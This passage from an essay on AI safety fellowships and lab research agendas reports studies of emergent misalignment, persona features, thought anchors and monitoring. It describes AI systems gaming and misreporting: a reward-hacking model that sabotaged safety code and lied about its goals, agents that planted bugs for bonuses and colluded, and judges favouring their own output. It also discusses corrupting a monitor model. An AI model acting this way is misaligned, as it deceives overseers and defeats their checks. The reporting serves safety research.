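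Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for bad answers instead of giving it examples to copy. The model became misaligned even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. The researchers inferred that misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Before some of its answers, the model wrote that it was adopting a "bad boy persona".

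To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. From its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and added each one in turn to the original model. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed much of their bad behaviour.

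The persona feature also worked as an early warning. When 5% of the training data was malicious, the model still passed every test for misalignment, but the toxic persona feature was already more active. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code.

OpenAI examined a frontier model, GPT-4o, in a way that nobody outside the company could have, while the fellows used models that anyone can download. The two groups still reached similar conclusions within weeks of each other, and OpenAI then recommended the fellows' models to other researchers who wanted to study the effect.

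In the acknowledgements of OpenAI's paper, Wang and colleagues thanked Evans for his feedback, as well as Hubinger, Jack Lindsey and Samuel Marks of Anthropic. Lindsey mentored the Anthropic fellows who dropped their own search for misaligned personas when they learned of OpenAI's work. The idea spread through a small group of people at different organisations who already talked to one another.

#### Anthropic's version

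OpenAI had also studied reward hacking. Two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks never gave a misaligned answer on the main test, but they became more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks.

As Evans described the study to Qureshi, Anthropic extended this work by letting a model learn to cheat in a realistic training environment, and found that it became misaligned more broadly. When researchers used the model to help with a real safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code. When asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned privately that its real goal was to maximize reward, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful.

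Within about a year, this accidental finding from a small nonprofit had affected how Anthropic, a frontier lab, trains its models. According to a SPAR project description, the company uses inoculation prompting to stop reward hacking from causing emergent misalignment. Fellows made this happen sooner by supplying better models and a clearer explanation, though the labs would probably have noticed Betley's result without them.

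OpenAI has also studied the opposite effect. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues asked whether rewarding good behaviour in realistic situations makes a model better behaved in general. Evans expects some generalisation of this kind but pointed out that it would be less useful than it sounds, because developers want one very particular kind of good behaviour with almost no exceptions, while nearly any kind of misalignment is bad.

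#### How well the result has held up

Researchers disagree about how stable emergent misalignment is and how easily developers can reverse it. Wang and colleagues reported that a GPT-4o model misaligned by training on insecure code returned almost to normal after training on 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, despite being unrelated to code.

Later work makes that cure look less convincing. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to repair misaligned models almost at once, but most of the recovery was explained by a difference in length between the good and bad examples. After the researchers made the lengths similar, they could repeatedly switch the models between good and bad behaviour. They concluded that the phenomenon was more brittle than earlier studies implied.

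Evans's group tried to fix misaligned models by mixing in good data, retraining them on good examples, and giving them an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour during training, which is the idea behind inoculation prompting. The models then passed ordinary tests, but often misbehaved again when a question resembled the original training data. In one experiment, the group trained a model on a mix of normal recipes and poisonous seafood recipes. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but if the user mentioned the maritime industry, it might suggest stealing cargo from ships.

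Here a nonprofit tested remedies that frontier labs had proposed or adopted. A developer relying on standard tests could miss the kind of failure Evans described, though the results don't prove that inoculation prompting fails at Anthropic, which trains much larger models in different ways.

Evans's group also showed that a model can learn harmful behaviour from data that looks harmless. It trained a model on 90 facts about an unnamed person, such as his favourite composer. Together the facts matched Adolf Hitler, which checking them one at a time would not have revealed. The model began to identify itself as Hitler and to express his political views, which the training data had not mentioned.

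University researchers have mostly supported the persona explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening individual features. They also searched a million web documents for text that might have produced these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The study of a pre-existing persona subspace found that four unrelated kinds of bad data relied on the same small set of directions, which was present before the training. Blocking those directions in the model's activations during training prevented the broad misalignment.

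### Thought anchors

Paul Bogdan and Uzay Macar had the same mentor as Soligo and Turner but studied a problem closer to Google DeepMind's existing interests. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), they and their colleagues tried to identify which sentences in a model's chain of thought determine its conclusion.

The obvious way to find which sentences matter in a model's reasoning is to interrupt the model after each one and force it to answer. If the answer changes after a sentence, that sentence seems important. Researchers including a group at Anthropic had used this approach in 2023. But it can pick out the wrong sentence, because a calculation late in the reasoning may change the forced answer even though an earlier sentence had made that calculation inevitable.

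Bogdan and Macar's alternative was to let the model finish. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and another 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence at that point. They ignored replacements that meant much the same thing as the original, since these would make any sentence look unimportant. They then compared the final answers:

importance = D(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence)

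D is the KL divergence again. Suppose a model answers "19" in 80% of runs and "20" in 20% with a sentence, but "19" in 30% and "20" in 70% without it. The sentence's importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. The importance would be zero if the sentence made no difference to the answers.

The researchers applied this method to ten hard mathematics questions that a 14-billion-parameter model got right between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect attempt at each question, and the attempts averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt about earlier steps or reconsidered them, had the most influence on the final answer. Calculations were the most common kind of sentence but usually had less influence, although they had looked the most important under the older method.

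One question shows the difference. The model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first worked towards the answer 20. But the first 6 is written as 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13 of its reasoning, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply at that sentence, well before it had calculated anything. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this rise.

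#### Looking inside the model

The resampling method treats the model as a black box, so the fellows checked it against two methods that examine the model's internals. Language models contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier words the model draws on as it writes. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some, which the fellows called receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Receiver heads tended to focus on sentences that involved planning, doubt or checking, and disabling them reduced the model's accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads.

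That still doesn't prove that one sentence caused another. For the third method, the researchers blocked all attention to a given sentence and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 attempts, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences close together. The two methods therefore agree broadly but often disagree about particular sentences.

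Some disagreement is expected because resampling measures a sentence's total influence, while blocking attention aims to measure only its direct influence. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses in the study. A sentence's position affects how much attention it receives, and blocking attention puts the model in a situation it did not encounter in training. The main results also come from one model's 20 attempts at mathematics problems. Reasoning about whether to deceive somebody, which matters more for safety, might have a different structure.

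#### Who contributed what

*Thought Anchors* has an unusually clear statement of who did what. The fellows, Bogdan and Macar, did the research, engineering and writing, and Nanda was the main supervisor. Arthur Conmy, Nanda's colleague at Google DeepMind, proposed the resampling method, the most important of the paper's three methods. Stefan Heimersheim, who is not an author, suggested some of the experiments.

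In the same MATS cohort, Jiachen Zhao and his mentor at Berkeley, Yiyou Sun, also worked on this problem. They tested whether a model relies on each step of its written reasoning. According to MATS, they found an internal direction that makes a model ignore a step when producing its answer.

Other researchers have used thought anchors for a purpose the fellows did not propose. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) aims to stop competitors from training their own models on a company's published reasoning. It uses receiver heads to find the influential sentences, many of which concern planning rather than facts or calculations. Altering these sentences might make the reasoning useless for training while leaving the answer and most of the content intact for ordinary users. This would protect the company's commercial advantage, but it is less clear that it would make the company's models safe.

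### Projects at LASR Labs and SPAR

Besides the oral presentation mentioned earlier, LASR Labs had two more papers at the main NeurIPS 2025 conference and won a best paper award at a workshop at another conference. These results don't show whose questions the teams were answering, though the supervisors' jobs give a slight indication.

LASR Labs named nine supervisors from its two most recent cohorts. Four worked for a frontier lab, two of whom also had another employer, and three worked at the UK AI Security Institute. The others were at Apollo Research and Arcadia Impact, the charity that runs LASR. The mix was similar according to an earlier LASR notice, with supervisors usually coming from Google DeepMind, the institute and leading British universities.

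One of the nine, Bartosz Cywiński, had been a MATS fellow under Conmy in summer 2025. He trained three models to hold secret knowledge and then compared ways of extracting it, some using only the models' answers and others using their internal activity. By autumn 2026 he was working at Google DeepMind and supervising at LASR. Heimersheim, who had suggested experiments for *Thought Anchors*, was another of the nine.

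#### SPAR projects with a history

For SPAR's spring 2026 round, Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri, neither of whom worked at a frontier lab, offered to build a test of situational awareness, meaning how well an AI agent understands its own circumstances. The new test was to replace one that Google DeepMind had published. According to SPAR, the project grew out of their earlier work with other mentees on improving DeepMind's test and defining situational awareness more precisely.

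At LawZero, a nonprofit, Damiano Fornasiere and Mirko Bronzi proposed studying whether one model could cause emergent misalignment in another through conversation. The proposal built on a nonprofit's discovery and on Anthropic's later work. Other researchers had found that examples in a prompt can make a model misaligned without any training, so Fornasiere and Bronzi reasoned that a conversation with another model might do the same. The worst case would be the corruption of a model used as a monitor, a safeguard that AI labs use, because a monitor has to read the output of the model it guards against.

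Yoav Tzfati's project on computer security moved from MATS to SPAR. At MATS in summer 2025, he and his mentor, Lisa Thiergart, worked on standards that would let AI companies protect their models against attacks by foreign governments. He argued that companies need to be able to adopt such protection quickly, before AI systems that automate research make the theft of a model catastrophic. By the following spring, he was recruiting SPAR mentees to develop the standard, known as SL5, through a task force set up for the purpose. Gabriel Kulp of RAND offered a related project to build a working prototype for using a frontier model on computers cut off from outside networks.

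In Tzfati's case, people outside the labs chose the problem and kept working on it after the fellowship. Their independence is limited, though, because a security standard only protects a model if the company that owns the model adopts it. The labs will therefore largely decide whether the work succeeds.

### Tests of what labs have reported

Fellows have also checked the labs' results directly. Nathan Delisle, a MATS fellow supervised by Steven Adler and Girish Sastry, asked whether the agentic misalignment results hold when Claude writes code and whether they hold in more natural situations. The abstract MATS published contains these questions but no findings, so it is evidence that a fellow could choose to test a lab's claim, but not that the claim held or failed.

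Another MATS team did report results on sabotage in code. Jennifer Nzambi, Ares Panos and Roger Dearnaley simulated a system in which AI agents reviewed one another's work and could earn bonuses for finding bugs. Agents exploited the bonuses by introducing bugs, at rates from 6.6% for GPT-5 to 62.9% for Gemini. Some also began to collude, without being instructed to, by sending their reviews to one another. The team's mentor was Samuel Albanie of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. He evidently didn't stop the team from reporting that his employer's model had done worst. Results from a simulation with such bonuses may be weak evidence of how often Gemini would introduce bugs in normal use.

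Companies often ask one copy of a model to check the work of another, a safeguard that only helps if the checker is impartial. Dipika Khullar and Jack Hopkins, mentored by Fabien Roger of Anthropic, tested this assumption and found that models rated their own output 12% more favourably than identical content from other sources. The effect was similar across ten frontier models.

These examples are strong evidence against the claim that lab mentors protect their employers from bad news. They are weaker evidence that fellows choose their own questions, because a lab has good reasons to want outsiders to find its models' faults. Delisle's project is more independent in that respect, since neither of his mentors worked for a lab. *Thought Anchors* is an intermediate case, because its mentors came from a lab, but the flaw it exposed was in a method used by a competitor, Anthropic.

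### Computational mechanics and Simplex

The best-known success of PIBBSS is probably Adam Shai's work on computational mechanics, which he continued at Simplex, an organisation he founded with Paul Riechers.

Computational mechanics studies how much an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. For example, a machine might have two hidden states, A and B. At each step it prints a 0 or a 1, then has a 10% chance of switching to the other state. The probability of printing 0 is 80% in state A and 20% in state B. An observer sees only the printed digits and has to work out which state the machine is probably in.

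The observer starts with no idea, so the probability of A is 50%. Seeing a 0 raises it to 80% by Bayes' rule. Because the machine may then have switched, the probability that it is in A at the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. A second 0 raises this next-step probability to about 84%, and a 1 after that lowers it to about 55%.

In general, let η be a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. Let T be a table for the digit x, whose entries give the probability of printing x and moving from one state to another. After the observer sees x, the new belief is

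η′ = ηT / (the sum of the entries of ηT)

Every possible belief is a point on a line if the machine has two hidden states, or a point in a triangle if it has three. Mathematicians call such a shape a simplex, which is also the organisation's name. As the observer sees more digits, the belief jumps from point to point, and the machine's rules determine which points it can reach. These points can form an intricate pattern even when the machine is simple.

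The central result is that small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, develop this pattern when they learn to predict the output of such a machine. Xavier Poncini of Simplex summarised it for SPAR as a "belief geometry" in the model's activations. The network is trained only to predict the next symbol and is given no information about the hidden states. But two beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol and different predictions for later ones, so the network has to distinguish them to predict well throughout.

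This lets researchers calculate in advance what an ideal predictor should represent and then look for it in the network, an advantage that most interpretability research lacks. For a language model trained on the internet, however, nobody knows the hidden machine that generates the data. Poncini's project sought to find out whether a suitable prompt can induce the same geometry in a full-sized language model, which would help show whether the theory applies beyond toy examples.

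#### What PIBBSS contributed

Shai brought this idea to PIBBSS, which seems to have then developed it. In the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Nora Ammann called this a great example of how PIBBSS could help early ideas develop, but added that Shai's ideas were "already relatively mature" compared with others it might help.

MATS also claims some credit, since it lists Simplex among the start-ups its alumni have co-founded. Both claims may be fair, as with the papers that MATS and Anthropic both count.

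Simplex researchers now mentor new researchers. Poncini mentors at SPAR, and Riechers mentored Jake Ward at MATS in summer 2025. Ward studied how little a model has to change to learn to reason. He trained the smallest kind of LoRA adapter and recovered 73% to 90% of a reasoning model's performance on standard tests. The project did not use belief geometry, so Riechers was not simply assigning parts of Simplex's own agenda.

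This case is the best example in this section of agenda-setting outside the labs. A researcher from another field chose the problem and the method, and an organisation outside the frontier labs now continues the work. There is no evidence that any lab has changed its models or research because of it.

### The founding of Apollo Research

Apollo Research is a more influential example. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, was a MATS fellow, and he has said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". A founder can judge this better than most alumni because he knows how he met his colleagues and when he decided to start, but he can't know whether he would have founded something similar a year later.

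Hobbhahn now mentors at MATS himself. In summer 2025, two of his fellows, Simon Storf and Rich Barton-Cooper, built monitors to detect scheming by AI agents. They trained their first version on examples of sabotage and tested it on agents that cheated at programming tasks. They then changed their approach, training a monitor on artificial examples and giving it only the agent's actions to judge.

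Other Apollo staff supervise fellows too. One fellowship helped to create Apollo, and Apollo's staff have proposed research questions for several others. For SPAR's spring 2026 round, Mia Hopman suggested measuring the probability that a model will produce a scheming answer, instead of waiting for it to produce one, because a gradual rise might give earlier warning. Alexander Meinke proposed studying whether a model identifies itself with its parameters or only with its current conversation, and whether longer training changes that.

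MATS quoted Hobbhahn's remark in an advertisement for new applicants, where a programme has no reason to quote a fellow whose organisation failed or never got started. MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded a start-up, which would be roughly 45 of its first 446 fellows, but it names only six of the start-ups. It doesn't report how many of its alumni's organisations still exist, or how many do research that no lab was already doing.
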